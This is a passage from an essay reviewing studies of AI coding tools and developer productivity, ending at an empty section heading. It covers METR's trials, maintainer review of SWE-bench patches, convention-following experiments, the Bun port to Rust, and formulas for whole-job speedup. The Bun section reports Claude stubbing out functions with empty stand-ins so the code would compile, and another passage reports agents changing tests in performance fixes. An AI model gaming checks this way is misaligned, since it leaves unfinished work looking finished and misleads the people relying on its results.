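Two of this maintainer's AI-allowed tasks took far longer than forecast. Finding out why one test sometimes ran for more than 70 seconds took over four hours instead of half an hour, and writing tests for a long list of known bugs took more than four hours instead of one. Without AI, one repair took 6 minutes instead of 20, but an infrastructure task took 90 minutes instead of 60. These times don't show whether AI caused the two long overruns, because those tasks might have taken even longer without it. To estimate AI's effect, METR needed a few hundred tasks, randomly assigned to allow or forbid AI.

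How the AI failed is more informative than the individual times. jsdom has to follow the published web specifications exactly. When the maintainer worked on a newer kind of style rule, Gemini 2.5 Pro kept adding a numeric constant that the specification doesn't contain. Older kinds of rule have such constants, and the model had presumably learned the pattern from its training data. Resemblance to familiar code probably helped the AI in the HTTP server trial, but in jsdom it led to a plausible mistake that someone who knew the specification well had to catch.

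Repetitive work went better for a while. After many corrections to the prompt, the agent wrote three or four tests in a row that needed no changes. Then its output deteriorated and the maintainer had to restart the session. Without AI, the maintainer had none of these interruptions and wrote code in a project they knew thoroughly, on tasks they had already judged to be small. They found some of the repetitive tasks more engaging with AI, though not faster.

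Some of the trouble came from the tools of early 2025, which were slow to find files and could not coordinate changes across several repositories. Better agents may fix these problems without any change to the codebase. The maintainer also thought that running several agents in parallel would have been more productive than guiding one at a time, but the trial was not set up to measure this.

### Small codebases and newcomers

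Laboratory experiments with existing code tend to use far smaller programs, because participants have to learn them in the session. Qiao and colleagues gave 15 graduate students a 3,818-line part of a sports analytics website. Each student added two features of similar difficulty to the user profile, a distance field and a picture selector, using GitHub Copilot for only one of them. They had 30 minutes for each feature, which consisted of three subtasks with 13 automatic tests in total.

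The first subtask took 21.4 minutes on average without Copilot and 10.5 minutes with it, a reduction of 50.7%. The students also passed more tests with Copilot, 7.2 on average instead of 4.2. But they did no better on questions about how the code worked, scoring 48% with Copilot and 52% without it (p = 0.59). Ten of the 15 said that Copilot had not helped them understand the codebase. One student passed every test by pasting in Copilot's first solution but scored poorly on the questions.

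Every student worked without Copilot first, which makes the time saving hard to interpret. When they got Copilot, they had already spent half an hour in the same codebase on a very similar feature. If that practice alone would have cut the time by 30%, Copilot's own time ratio would be about 0.70 instead of 0.49. The researchers alternated which feature came first, which balances the features' difficulty but not the effect of practice. Practice should also have improved the students' understanding in the second session, yet their comprehension scores did not rise, so it may have hidden a loss caused by Copilot. With only 15 people, a moderate effect on comprehension in either direction remains possible.

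*The Effects of GitHub Copilot on Computing Students' Programming Effectiveness* (Shihab, Hundhausen and colleagues, 2025), an earlier experiment with the same codebase, found that ten undergraduates were 35% faster with Copilot. It used the same fixed order, so it has the same problem. *ChatGPT* (2026), a study of ten people changing unfamiliar code, found that three of five finished with AI and one of five without. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about half the time. With or without AI, all the participants with a high understanding of the system finished, and all those with a low understanding failed.

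Borg and colleagues recruited mostly professional developers and examined what happens when one person's code passes to another. In late 2024, 76 people added a feature to a Java recipe website of about 2,500 lines, 39 with AI and 37 without. The median time was 30.7% shorter with AI. However, this comparison was not randomized, because the researchers assigned people to AI according to their habits and preferences. About half of all participants in the study took breaks, and the researchers had to rely on many of these participants' own estimates of how long they had worked.

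The researchers randomly assigned one of these solutions to each of another 75 developers, who extended it without AI. Those who got AI-assisted code took a median of 136 minutes, and the others took 173. The difference was not significant (p = 0.56), and its interval runs from 90 minutes faster to 38 minutes slower with AI-assisted code. Code quality scores were nearly identical, at 8.49 and 8.44 out of 10. The researchers had planned for 128 people in this phase, and with 75 they could reliably detect only fairly large effects. The result suggests that AI assistance does not severely damage maintainability over a single handover, but it provides little evidence about small effects or years of accumulated changes.

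Twenty-eight of the participants' remarks concerned unfamiliar technology, such as recent versions of Java or the Spring Boot framework, and several experienced programmers said that AI had helped them apply what they knew from other languages. Part of the measured saving may therefore come from AI's help with unfamiliar tools rather than with an unfamiliar codebase. Maintainers like those in METR's trial seldom need that kind of help on their own projects.

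### Do the gains vanish in mature code?

The HTTP server trial and METR's trial invite a simple story in which AI speeds up new projects and slows down work on old ones. Their time ratios, 0.44 and 1.19, differ by a factor of about 2.7. Chance is unlikely to explain all of that, because even at the nearest ends of the two confidence intervals the ratios still differ by a factor of about 1.3. But the codebase was only one of many things that differed:

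| | Peng and colleagues | Becker and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Year | 2022 | 2025 |
| Participants | Freelancers hired online | Long-standing contributors |
| Main tools | Early Copilot | Cursor with Claude Sonnet models |
| Work | One assigned program | 246 tasks of the developers' own |
| Pay | More for finishing sooner | $150 an hour |
| What the researchers timed | Elapsed time until 12 tests passed | Reported working time, including changes after review |
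| What they randomized | People | Tasks |

The best argument for the simple explanation is that the tools had improved. If codebases made no difference, developers with 2025 models should have gained more than freelancers with the original Copilot, but they gained less. Something about the people, the work or the measurement must have outweighed three years of progress, though not necessarily the codebase. Agents also require developers to write instructions, wait, and review changes to several files at once, which completion tools largely don't.

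Pay may have contributed too. METR paid developers by the hour, which didn't by itself favor either condition but gave them little financial reason to avoid waiting for an agent or experimenting with it. The recordings show a somewhat larger share of idle time on AI-allowed tasks.

Different standards for when a task counts as finished probably explain only a small part of the gap. METR's developers had to satisfy reviewers, who expect more than passing automatic tests. But the time they spent on changes after review differed by only six minutes on average, on tasks that took about two hours. Developers would also have done some of the work to meet reviewers' expectations earlier, when they cleaned up AI code before submitting it.

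Experiments that fall between the two trials make it harder to blame existing code as such:

| Study | Existing code | Participants' knowledge of it | Time ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peng and colleagues | A small template | None needed | 0.44 |
| Qiao and colleagues | 3,818 lines | New to it, but practiced before using AI | 0.49 on the first subtask |
| Shihab and colleagues | 3,818 lines | New to it, but practiced before using AI | 0.65 if "35% faster" means less time |
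| Borg and colleagues | About 2,500 lines | New to it | 0.69, not randomized |
| Paradis and colleagues | Ten files in Google's codebase | Employees new to this code | 0.79, adjusted |
| Becker and colleagues | 1.1 million lines on average | Five years on average | 1.19 |

All the studies of newcomers to existing code have time ratios below 1, although practice or self-selection could account for part of the time saved in three of them, and the adjusted Google estimate is not statistically significant. On this evidence, working in existing code is not enough to eliminate the speedup from AI. The table cannot separate the effect of codebase size from that of familiarity, because the student and recipe experiments tested newcomers on small codebases, while METR tested experts on large ones. Even the smallest project in METR's trial, at around 30,000 lines, was about eight times the size of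 the students' website.

Google's trial comes closest to being an exception to that pattern, since its engineers worked within an enormous company codebase but did not know the part they had to change. However, their task involved only ten files. A codebase's size may matter less than how much of it a developer has to understand to make a given change. Correcting a label on one line of an 8-million-line program can be easier than redesigning a 5,000-line program.

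Becker and colleagues say their results are compatible with large speedups on small new projects and on unfamiliar codebases. They did not expect the slowdown to be permanent, and METR's late-2025 rerun, which points to a speedup, supports this view. The popular conclusion is too broad. The study supports only the conclusion that, with the tools of early 2025, these developers were slower on average when they could use AI on short tasks in projects they knew very well.

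### Varying only the codebase

To isolate size, researchers could take one large program and build a reduced copy that keeps the part participants will change and everything it needs to run. They would then randomly assign developers to the full or the reduced version, and to AI or no AI. Everyone would add the same feature, with the same tools, tests and pay. The effect of size would be a ratio of two time ratios:

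time ratio in the full version ÷ time ratio in the reduced version

A result of 1 would mean the extra code didn't change how much AI helps, while 2.7 would mean codebase size alone could produce a gap as large as the one between the HTTP server trial and METR's.

To test the effect of familiarity, researchers could instead recruit maintainers of two similar projects and have each person do some tasks in their own project and some in the other, randomly assigning whether they can use AI for each task. People from both projects would do each task, so every task would have times from both insiders and outsiders. Age is the hardest of the three to test because researchers can't randomly assign a program ten years of history. They could, however, give half the participants written explanations of old decisions to test whether missing knowledge is what makes old code difficult for AI.

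None of the experiments discussed here varied only the codebase. METR's breakdown by experience with a type of task comes closest, but METR did not randomize that experience.

Precision is a serious obstacle. Comparing two time ratios takes about four times as many tasks as estimating one overall ratio with the same precision, because each ratio is estimated from half the data and the comparison includes the errors of both. With 246 tasks as variable as METR's, such an experiment would have 80% power to detect only differences of about 1.6-fold or more. That is enough to test whether the codebase explains most of the 2.7-fold gap. Detecting a 1.2-fold difference would take roughly 1,500 tasks, and at METR's rate of pay the developers' time alone would cost more than $400,000.

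## Unwritten standards and how finished work is judged

An experiment that times programmers needs a rule for when the work is finished. In the Copilot trial, the clock stopped when twelve tests passed. Developers in METR's early-2025 trial usually had to satisfy a reviewer from their project as well. Tests mostly check whether the program gives the right output for a given input. Maintainers also expect documentation, new tests and a consistent style. They often enforce the project's *implicit standards*, which are requirements that appear in no specification or test, such as which of two similar helper functions new code should call.

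The rule for when a task counts as finished can change the measured gain a lot, even if everyone works in the same way. In a hypothetical example, a developer without AI needs 60 minutes to make a change work and another 10 to clean it up for the project. With AI, the code works after 25 minutes, but the clean-up takes 30 because the developer has to read code they didn't write, remove a needless helper function and rewrite the comments. AI therefore saves 35 minutes if timing stops when the code works, but only 15 if it includes the clean-up.

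| The clock stops when | Without AI | With AI | Time ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| the tests pass | 60 minutes | 25 minutes | 0.42 |
| a maintainer accepts the change | 70 minutes | 55 minutes | 0.79 |

The saving shrinks from 35 minutes to 15. Clean-up is only a seventh of the job without AI, but AI triples the time it takes. If clean-up took 45 minutes with AI, there would be no saving, and a test-based experiment would still report 0.42.

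AI's relative time savings can also be larger when measured to a maintainer's acceptance than to passing tests, because AI is often quick at writing documentation and tests. If the project required 40 minutes of such work and AI cut that to 10, the ratio would be 0.42 when the tests pass and 0.35 when a maintainer accepts. Whether measuring only until the tests pass overstates the savings therefore depends on how long people need to bring AI output up to the project's standard. A trial could record both times for every change.

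### Grading the same AI output both ways

METR's *Research Update* (2025) took 18 tasks from two projects in the early-2025 trial, stdlib and Hypothesis. The maintainers had needed 1.3 hours per task on average. An agent using Claude 3.7 Sonnet, one of the main models in that trial, attempted the tasks without human help. METR then ran the agent's code against tests it had not seen, which the developers had written for their own versions. The code passed these tests in 38% of attempts (95% interval 19% to 57%).

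METR staff also read 15 of the agent's changes and judged that the project could not merge any of them without substantial extra work, although with a sample of 15 the true share of mergeable changes could be as high as about one in five. Four of the 15 had passed the human-written tests. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, three had formatting or similar errors, and one had a fault in its core function that the human-written tests had missed.

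The reviewers estimated that a person would need 42 minutes on average to make one of the 15 changes mergeable, or 26 minutes for one that had passed the tests. These estimates seem inconsistent with the trial, in which developers were 19% slower when they could use AI. If every task took 78 minutes by hand and 42 minutes to repair after an agent's attempt, developers could have saved nearly half their time by giving every task to the agent.

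This is probably partly because the reviewers compared each change with the finished human version, so they already knew what it needed. The estimates also exclude time spent writing instructions, waiting, and deciding whether a draft is worth saving. METR calls them very rough. They are decent evidence that code which passes its tests can need a lot more work, but they don't measure the amount well.

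METR's later study, *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), used actual maintainers and many more changes. It examined SWE-bench Verified, which has 500 real issues from open-source projects and counts an issue as solved if the tests pass. Four maintainers of three of these projects (scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest) reviewed 296 AI-written changes for 95 issues. METR did not tell them which changes came from AI.

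The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had already merged, and they accepted 68%. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68, so a model with 34% of its changes accepted would score 50%. Even after this adjustment, maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI changes that passed the tests. The models' acceptance rates averaged 24 percentage points below their test-based scores, or 35 points without the adjustment.

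| | 2025 study | 2026 study |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 3.7 Sonnet, Opus 4 and Sonnet 4.5; GPT-5 |
| AI changes reviewed | 15 | 296 |
| Reviewers | METR staff | Four project maintainers |
| Average size of the human version | Over 500 lines | About 17 lines |
| Share passing the tests | 38% | From about a third (oldest model) to two thirds (newest) |
| Share acceptable | None of the 15 | About half of those that passed, adjusted |
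| Estimated repair time | 26 minutes if the tests passed, 42 overall | Not estimated |

Unwritten standards explain only some of the 2026 rejections. Maintainers rejected some changes for poor style or for ignoring the project's conventions, but they rejected others for breaking something else or failing to fix the issue. Researchers could catch more of the second kind of fault in experiments by adding tests, but style and judgment are much harder to automate.

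Maintainers ignored missing tests, which they would normally require, but each agent had a single attempt with no feedback, whereas a human contributor can respond to a reviewer's comments. METR thinks better prompting could fix many of the problems. In a timed experiment with a developer present, a rejected draft adds only the time needed to fix it, which may be short. METR asked the maintainers how close each change was to being acceptable, but not how long the remaining work would take, so the 24 points can't be converted into a time ratio.

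METR expressed the gap in terms of task length. Graded by the tests, Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded half the time on issues that take a person about 50 minutes. When maintainers graded its work, that length fell to about 8 minutes. Both estimates are uncertain because most of the benchmark's issues are short, but METR considers the large difference between them robust.

### Newer models

Claude Sonnet 4.5 is now more than a year old. METR found some signs of improvement among the models it tested, and the step from Opus 4 to Sonnet 4.5 mostly improved code quality. It also found weak evidence that acceptance was rising more slowly than test scores, but this disappeared when METR included only models that had led the field at release.

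A newer benchmark, FrontierCode, grades more of what maintainers care about. Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin, reports in *Introducing FrontierCode* that more than 20 open-source developers wrote tasks for their own projects and defined what they would merge, spending over 40 hours on each task. The grading covers test quality, style and whether a change stays within its scope, as well as correct behavior. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*, the score on its chart is a weighted rubric score, with zero for any submission that fails a "blocker" criterion. A score of 60% therefore doesn't mean that maintainers would merge 60% of the changes, and it doesn't measure how many minutes of repair remain.

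The best evidence on how 2026 models handle a project's conventions comes from a controlled experiment in *Precedent or Intent?* (Zhu, Xu and colleagues, 2026). The researchers built a small web application for managing tasks and projects, then asked agents running Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Sol to add a function that looks up a single task. Six details could be handled in either of two ways without affecting whether the program worked. For example, the function could return a task's ID as a number or as text.

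When the application contained no relevant examples, the agents nearly always chose the same option, such as numeric IDs. When all six existing functions used the opposite option, the agents copied them in 359 of 360 trials. The instructions did tell the agents to follow the existing conventions, as many projects' contribution guides do, but did not list those conventions.

The agents were much less reliable when the existing code was inconsistent. They adopted an option 96% of the time when all three functions that dealt with tasks used it and the three that dealt with projects didn't, 4% of the time when only the project functions used it, and 49% of the time when two of the three task functions used it. The last case resembles a project halfway through replacing an old style. The maintainers know which style is being replaced, but the code doesn't show it, so about half of the agents'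 new functions would need correcting.

A written rule solved most of this problem. Zhu and colleagues made every existing function contradict the option they wanted, then tried different kinds of guidance with two of the agents on two of the six details. The agents produced a correct result in 59 of 60 trials when a sentence named the option and gave it priority over existing code, in 38 when they had only a code sample, and in none without guidance. In four real open-source projects, adding a rule to the file that the agent loads automatically raised the number of successful trials from 0 to 117 out of 120.

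Unwritten standards vary greatly in difficulty. Recent agents can pick up a convention that nearby code follows consistently, and they will usually follow one that somebody writes down. The experiment doesn't cover requirements that someone first has to remember exist, such as keeping an odd line of code because one customer runs old software.

The length of a trial also matters. If a developer spends an hour writing rules for the agent and each change then needs five minutes less clean-up, it takes twelve changes to recover the hour. A two-hour experiment would include the time spent writing the rules but end before most of the savings.

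### Can software replace the reviewer?

Reviewers are expensive, so researchers would like an AI model to decide when work is good enough. The Remote Labor Index, a benchmark of real freelance projects in fields such as architecture, animation and web development, shows one way this can go wrong. Human evaluators judge whether an AI's work is at least as good as a paid professional's. Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* describes an automated judge that its researchers tuned on four older models until it matched the human evaluators' combined success rate of 3.3%. They then applied it to two newer models:

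| Model | Success rate, human evaluators | Success rate, automated judge |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 6.25% | 17.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.33% | 18.8% |

The judge still ranked the models in nearly the right order, but it greatly exaggerated the progress. It scored Opus 4.8 as succeeding about six times as often as the older models, compared with about two and a half times by human judgment. The judge was poor at operating professional software. GPT-5.5 had submitted an attractive picture of a bathroom made by an image generator, along with a crude 3D model, and a judge had to open the 3D model and inspect it to notice the mismatch.

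Most of these projects aren't programming, and a model can inspect code more easily than a 3D scene. But the error grew with newer models, so it could still bias productivity trials. If a trial compared an old model with a new one and used such a judge to decide when each task was finished, the judge would accept the new model's work too early more often. Random assignment wouldn't remove that bias. Researchers could have people review a sample from each group to check that the judge is equally strict with both.

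### Tests and maintainers also make mistakes

Tests can reject good work. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* notes that developers write the tests in a pull request to check one specific change, so the tests may fail a different but equally valid solution. For example, a test might call a function by a name that the task description never mentions. In a timed trial, the clock would then keep running after the work was done. METR found little of this in its 2026 study. Only one of 27 issues had a change that maintainers accepted even though it had failed the tests. But the issues came from SWE-bench Verified, which had already been screened for unfair tests.

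Maintainers disagree with one another and with their own projects' past decisions, as the 68% acceptance rate for old human changes shows. They may also react to a suspicion that AI wrote a change. *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests* (Vanderose, 2026) examined pull requests that maintainers had flagged as low-value AI output. Most maintainers gave no reason, and the reasons others gave ranged from failed builds to "looks AI to me".

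A researcher who wants to know how much work an AI-assisted change needs should hide its origin from reviewers, as METR did, but a developer who wants to know how soon a project will accept the change has to account for reviewers' suspicion of AI.

Accepted work isn't always finished. Barnett (2026), in *Who Finishes the Job?*, followed 6,774 merged changes by five coding agents and 5,044 merged human changes from the same projects and period. The odds that a change later needed a fix were 1.62 times as high for the agents. If 10% of human changes needed a fix, about 15% of agent changes would. Agents and people may have worked on different kinds of change, so the difference isn't necessarily due to AI. The fixes may also take people little time, since agents alone wrote 76% of them.

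Maintainers can miss a fault when nobody has tested for it. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) studied agents' attempts to make slow code faster. Agents changed tests in more than a third of these fixes, but only one fix in nine included a performance test. Most of the tests that maintainers merged with the fixes also passed on the old, slow code.

### Half a million lines in eleven days

*Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes a project that should have been close to the worst possible task for AI if large existing codebases were the main obstacle. Bun is a widely used program for running JavaScript. Its creator, Jarred Sumner, supervised up to 64 copies of Claude at a time as they translated its 535,496 lines of code from the language Zig into Rust. The work took eleven days in May 2026, from start to merge, and the AI use cost about $165,000 at list prices.

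Sumner works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025, and used a pre-release version of the company's Fable 5. There was no control group. Sumner estimates that three engineers who knew the code would have needed about a year. *The Pulse*, from the newsletter The Pragmatic Engineer, suggests that rewrites usually overrun such estimates, because the old program keeps gaining features that the new one then needs. Even a fifth of Sumner's estimate would be about seven months of one engineer's time.

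The translation was unusually easy to check. The old program showed what the new one should do with any input. Bun's tests, which made over a million checks, were in TypeScript, so they could run unchanged on the Rust version. The Rust compiler also reported about 16,000 errors, which the agents worked through module by module. Two days after the first full test run, the number of failing test files had fallen from 972 to 23.

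Sumner also removed most questions of taste from the task. The Rust code was to look like the Zig code and keep its architecture, and the team would make it more natural Rust later. Before the agents started, Sumner spent about three hours with Claude working out how to translate common patterns, and Claude turned the results into a written guide. Other copies of Claude then reviewed every change against the guide. Sumner decided when to merge, so the code didn't need an outside maintainer's approval.

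Problems arose where the checks had gaps. When Sumner asked for all the modules to compile, Claude replaced some functions with empty stand-ins, which compile. The finished port introduced 19 known regressions, all since fixed. One came from a temporary value that lowered the number of long file names Bun could store from 8.4 million to about 270,000, a limit that real projects exceeded.

The eleven-day figure also depends on counting the work as finished at the merge, which happened when every test passed on all six platforms. Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code began using the port in mid-June, about six weeks after work started. When Sumner described the project on July 8, the team had completed eleven rounds of security review since the merge, and the first regular release was still to come. A rewrite by hand would have needed follow-up work too, so a fair comparison would measure both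 at the same stage, but nobody knows how long the later stages would have taken by hand.

### Checkable or uncheckable, new or old

The port shows that a large, old codebase and an expert owner don't rule out a very large gain. Better models are part of the reason, since METR's developers had nothing like 64 copies of Fable 5. But the nature of the task probably mattered as well. The greenfield and brownfield labels put the Bun port in the same category as METR's early-2025 tasks, although their targets were very different:

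| | Complete target that a machine can check | Target partly unstated |
|---|---|---|
| New code | The toy HTTP server | A first version of an app for a client who isn't sure what they want |
| Existing code | The Bun port | A change that must satisfy a project's maintainers |

Experiments have mostly compared new code with few unstated requirements (top left of the table) with older code that has many (bottom right). A gap between the two could come from the age of the code, the unstated requirements or both. Much real greenfield work involves new code with many unstated requirements (top right), so results from building a toy server provide little evidence about it.

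A checkable target should help an agent more than it helped the early Copilot. An agent can run the tests, read the errors and try again while the developer does something else. With a code-completion tool, the developer has to do those steps. This may be one reason the students in Vaithilingam and colleagues' trial gained so little on short tasks with complete instructions.

One port can't establish that checkability matters more than whether code is new or old, especially since successful rewrites are more likely to get a public write-up than failed ones. Besides giving the agents a target, the old code contained a working solution to every design problem, so they only had to translate it. Writing a new program with an equally thorough test suite but nothing to copy might take much longer.

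Researchers could test whether AI is limited by the age and size of the code or mainly by unstated requirements. Developers would make changes that a mature project needs. Half would get the usual short issue description, and the other half would also get a full set of tests and the reviewers' expectations in writing. Within each half, the researchers would randomly allow or forbid AI, and maintainers who didn't know the assignments would decide when each change was finished. If the age and size of the code limit AI, the ratio of completion time with AI to time without it should be about the same in both halves. If unstated requirements are the main problem, the ratio should be clearly lower for the developers who got the tests and written standards. The time spent writing those standards must also count, at least if the result is meant to apply to projects that don't have them yet.

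## From one assignment to the whole job

A programmer's week might include a small new tool like the toy HTTP server, several repairs to an old project, and a day of meetings and reviews. A trial with one assignment measures AI's effect on only one of these. To estimate the effect on the whole week, researchers have to combine results for each kind of work, weighted by the time each kind takes.

### The share-weighted rule

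If a kind of work takes t hours without AI and has a time ratio of r, it takes r × t hours with AI. Adding up these hours for every kind gives the length of the same week with AI. Dividing that by the length of the week without AI gives the rule:

overall time ratio = s₁r₁ + s₂r₂ + … + sₙrₙ

Each s is one kind's share of the total time without AI, and each r is that kind's time ratio. The shares add up to 1.

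AI cannot save more time on a task than the task takes. If a task fills 10% of the working week and AI made it instantaneous, the week's work would still take 90% as long as before, a speedup factor of only 1.11.

The shares and ratios in this example are invented:

| Kind of work | Share of time without AI | Time ratio | Share × ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| New self-contained code | 15% | 0.45 | 0.0675 |
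| Changes to mature code | 45% | 0.95 | 0.4275 |
| Debugging and analysis | 25% | 0.85 | 0.2125 |
| Review and coordination | 15% | 1.00 | 0.1500 |
| Whole week | 100% | | 0.8575 |

Forty hours of work would take 34.3 hours with AI, a speedup factor of 1.17. A trial that tested only new, self-contained code would give a factor of 2.2.

New code accounts for more than half of the time saved, but little more can be saved there. Even if AI reduced the time for new code to zero, the overall ratio would only fall to 0.79. Lowering the ratio for mature code from 0.95 to 0.80 would save as much.

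Now suppose nobody has tested debugging and analysis, and its ratio could be anywhere from 0.3 to 1.2. The other three kinds contribute 0.645, so the overall ratio lies between 0.645 + 0.25 × 0.3 = 0.72 and 0.645 + 0.25 × 1.2 = 0.945, which means a speedup factor between 1.06 and 1.39. More precise measurements of the other kinds wouldn't narrow the range of the overall ratio, because its width is the untested share times the width of the range for that share's ratio. If researchers had tested only new code and the same limits applied to everything else, the overall ratio could be anywhere from 0.32 to 1.09, so they wouldn't know whether AI saved time overall.

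The calculation assumes that people do the same mix of work with AI as without it, that nobody has to wait for anyone else, and that the effect on the tested tasks holds for other tasks of the same kind. All three assumptions can fail, and good figures for each kind of task's share of the job are also hard to find.

### How developers spend their time

Surveys disagree widely about how much of a developer's time goes to writing code. *Time Warp* (Kumar, Goel and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 484 Microsoft developers in mid-2024 about the hours they had spent on 16 activities. Coding took about 11% of the week, communication and meetings 12%, debugging 9%, designing systems 6% and code review 5%. These figures are probably medians, because each of the other eleven activities took less time than these five, and means would therefore add up to less than 100%. If so, they can't be used directly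 as weights, which must add up to 1. Only 8% of the invited developers responded, and the survey took place during a security push at Microsoft.

Meyer, Barr and colleagues, in *Today was a Good Day*, analyzed 5,971 responses from an earlier group of Microsoft developers. According to *Satisfaction and Performance of Software Developers during Enforced Work from Home* (2021), that group spent 17% of a typical day coding and 14% fixing bugs. The shares were similar for developers working from home in 2020, at 18% to 20% for coding and 10% to 11% for bugs. Russo, Hanel and colleagues (2021), in *The Daily Life of Software Engineers during the COVID-19 Pandemic*, asked 192 engineers about the same 15 activities, and the average shares correlated at 0.84 with those from Microsoft. Answers to these questions therefore seem fairly stable.

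Programming can take up a much larger share of the day elsewhere. At the company in *Understanding coordination in global software engineering* (2020), developers programmed for 5.4 hours a day, tested for 1.6 and met for about two, so programming was about 60% of their day.

Much of the disagreement is probably about what counts as coding. *Knowledge Activation* (2026) cites a survey by JetBrains, which makes programming tools, that puts coding at over 60% of working time if it includes activities such as debugging and refactoring. Thomas Zimmermann, who worked on the Microsoft survey with Meyer, said in a Microsoft Research podcast (2019) that a typical Microsoft engineer spent about half the day on development, but wrote code for only 96 minutes on a good day and 66 on a bad one.

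These differences change the result a lot. The table below shows the speedup factor for the whole job if AI affects only coding and the Copilot trial's time ratio of 0.44 holds for all coding. The last column shows the factor if coding took no time.

| Developers | Coding share | Factor at a ratio of 0.44 | Factor if coding took no time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, 2024 (Kumar and colleagues) | 11% | 1.07 | 1.12 |
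| Microsoft, typical day (Meyer and colleagues) | 17% | 1.10 | 1.20 |
| *Understanding coordination in global software engineering* | 60% | 1.50 | 2.50 |

Another mismatch is that surveys divide time by activity, such as coding or debugging, while experiments usually time whole tasks. Fixing a bug can involve reading, debugging, writing code and testing, and METR's 19% slowdown applies to their combined time. AI also moves time from one activity to another. In the 74 screen recordings that Becker and colleagues labeled, developers who could use AI spent a smaller share of their time actively coding and searching for information, and a larger share prompting, waiting and reviewing output. A researcher who looked only at coding time could find a saving on tasks that took longer overall.

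Companies' records of assigned tasks match the experiments better. In *Does AI Assistance Mean Engineers Are Doing Less Coding Work?*, Chen and Stratton used machine learning to sort about 17 million items from the task-tracking program Jira into twelve categories, such as bugs, refactoring and security. They called a category "AI-exposed" if it relied on coding but needed little knowledge of the company. These categories made up 54% of a worker's monthly tasks before AI adoption. This is a share of tasks rather than hours, so calculating time saved also requires the average hours per task in each category.

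None of these sources covers AI researchers. Kwa (2026), who works at METR, assumes that coding took half of a researcher's time before AI, because that was roughly the median of the estimates that people he asked found reasonable. He says he is very unsure about the figure.

### When one task stands for a whole category

Even with accurate shares, an experiment can mislead if the tested tasks aren't typical of their category. In the invented week, suppose the ratio of 0.45 came from well-specified programs, which take up half the time spent on new code. If the ratio for the other half is 0.90, the ratio for all new code is 0.675, and the overall ratio rises from 0.86 to 0.89.

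METR raises a similar objection to a 2025 estimate by Tamkin and McCrory that using Claude increases productivity across the economy by about 17%. Tamkin and McCrory found that people regularly used Claude for about 11% of work tasks, weighted by wages, and estimated that it reduced the time for these tasks by 80%. But they estimated the time savings from particular requests to Claude and took the weights from an official list of much broader tasks. One task on the list is preparing invoices, reports, memos, letters and financial statements. An office worker may ask Claude only for the memos it writes well, so a fivefold speedup on those requests is little evidence of a similar speedup on the rest of the task.

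Experiments that use participants' own tasks can have the opposite problem if participants withhold some of them. One developer in METR's second trial admitted avoiding tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours by hand.

### When AI changes the mix of work

People tend to do more of whatever AI makes cheap. METR's *Task Substitution and Uplift* shows how much this can change the answer. Suppose an engineer works eight hours a day, half on documents and half on pull requests. A document always takes an hour, while AI cuts a pull request from five hours to one. The engineer keeps dividing the day equally:

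| | Documents per day | Pull requests per day |
|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 4 | 0.8 |
| With AI | 4 | 4 |

With AI, the old day's output would take 4.8 hours instead of eight, a speedup factor of 1.67. But the new day's output would have taken 24 hours without AI, a factor of 3. Both figures are correct, but the first measures how much faster people could do their old work, and the second measures how much longer their current work would take without AI.

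The share-weighted rule, with shares from before AI, applies to old work. *Formal Uplift* (Cunningham and Whitfill, 2026) gives general formulas for both old and new work. For new work, the factor is the average of the speedup factors, weighted by shares of time *with* AI. Here that is half of 1 plus half of 5, or 3. Averaging speedup factors this way would be wrong for old work. Averaging time ratios with shares from after AI adoption would also be wrong, unless the shares have not changed. This is a problem for new surveys, because most developers now use AI and their answers describe the new mix.

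Neither factor directly measures how much more valuable the engineer's work has become. The old mix leaves out the benefit of the extra pull requests. The new mix counts each of them as worth five hours, although the engineer didn't think most of them were worth that much time before. If the value of a day's work is the square root of the product of documents and pull requests, it rises by a factor of 2.24. Under METR's assumptions, the gain in value always lies between these two factors. One of those assumptions is that people know how much AI speeds up each task, but the developers in METR's early-2025 trial did not.

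METR uses the term "Cadillac tasks" for tasks that people do only because AI has made them quick. One of *Formal Uplift*'s two authors started building personal apps with Claude Code once the model could produce a working app in one attempt. Each app would previously have taken months, so the speedup is very large, but he had made almost no such apps before, which suggests they weren't worth much to him.

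For AI research, the estimated speedup could depend more on which question is asked than on the measurement. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. If each line is as useful as before, coding still takes half of researchers' time, and AI speeds up nothing else, then their old work would go 1.78 times as fast. Their new work would have taken 4.5 times as long without AI. Under a standard economic model that Kwa uses, research output would rise by a factor of 2.83, the square root of 8. With a coding share of 30%, that factor would be 1.87, and with 70% it would be 4.29. Kwa warns that AI code may be wordier or less useful than handwritten code, which would lower all of these figures.

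So far, there is little sign that developers have shifted much between broad categories of tasks. After firms adopted Copilot or Cursor, the AI-exposed share of tasks in Chen and Stratton's Jira data rose by only one percentage point. But developers may have switched to easier tasks within each category, and the analysis didn't cover newer agents that work alone.

### Waiting for other people

The share-weighted rule adds up hours of work, but a company also cares when the work is finished. Suppose a change takes a day to write and then waits two days for review. Halving the writing time saves half a day of work but shortens the total time by only a sixth, from three days to two and a half.

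Faster coding can also lengthen the wait for review. Suppose a team writes eight changes a week and can review ten. If AI raises the number written to 12, the team can still finish only ten. Coding output has risen by 50% and finished work by 25%, and two more changes join the queue every week. The rule avoids this problem only if developers can use the time they save to help with reviewing.

METR found that developers often work on something else while an agent runs, which makes it hard to record how long each task took. Two one-hour tasks may then overlap and take less than two hours in total.

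### What happened when firms adopted AI

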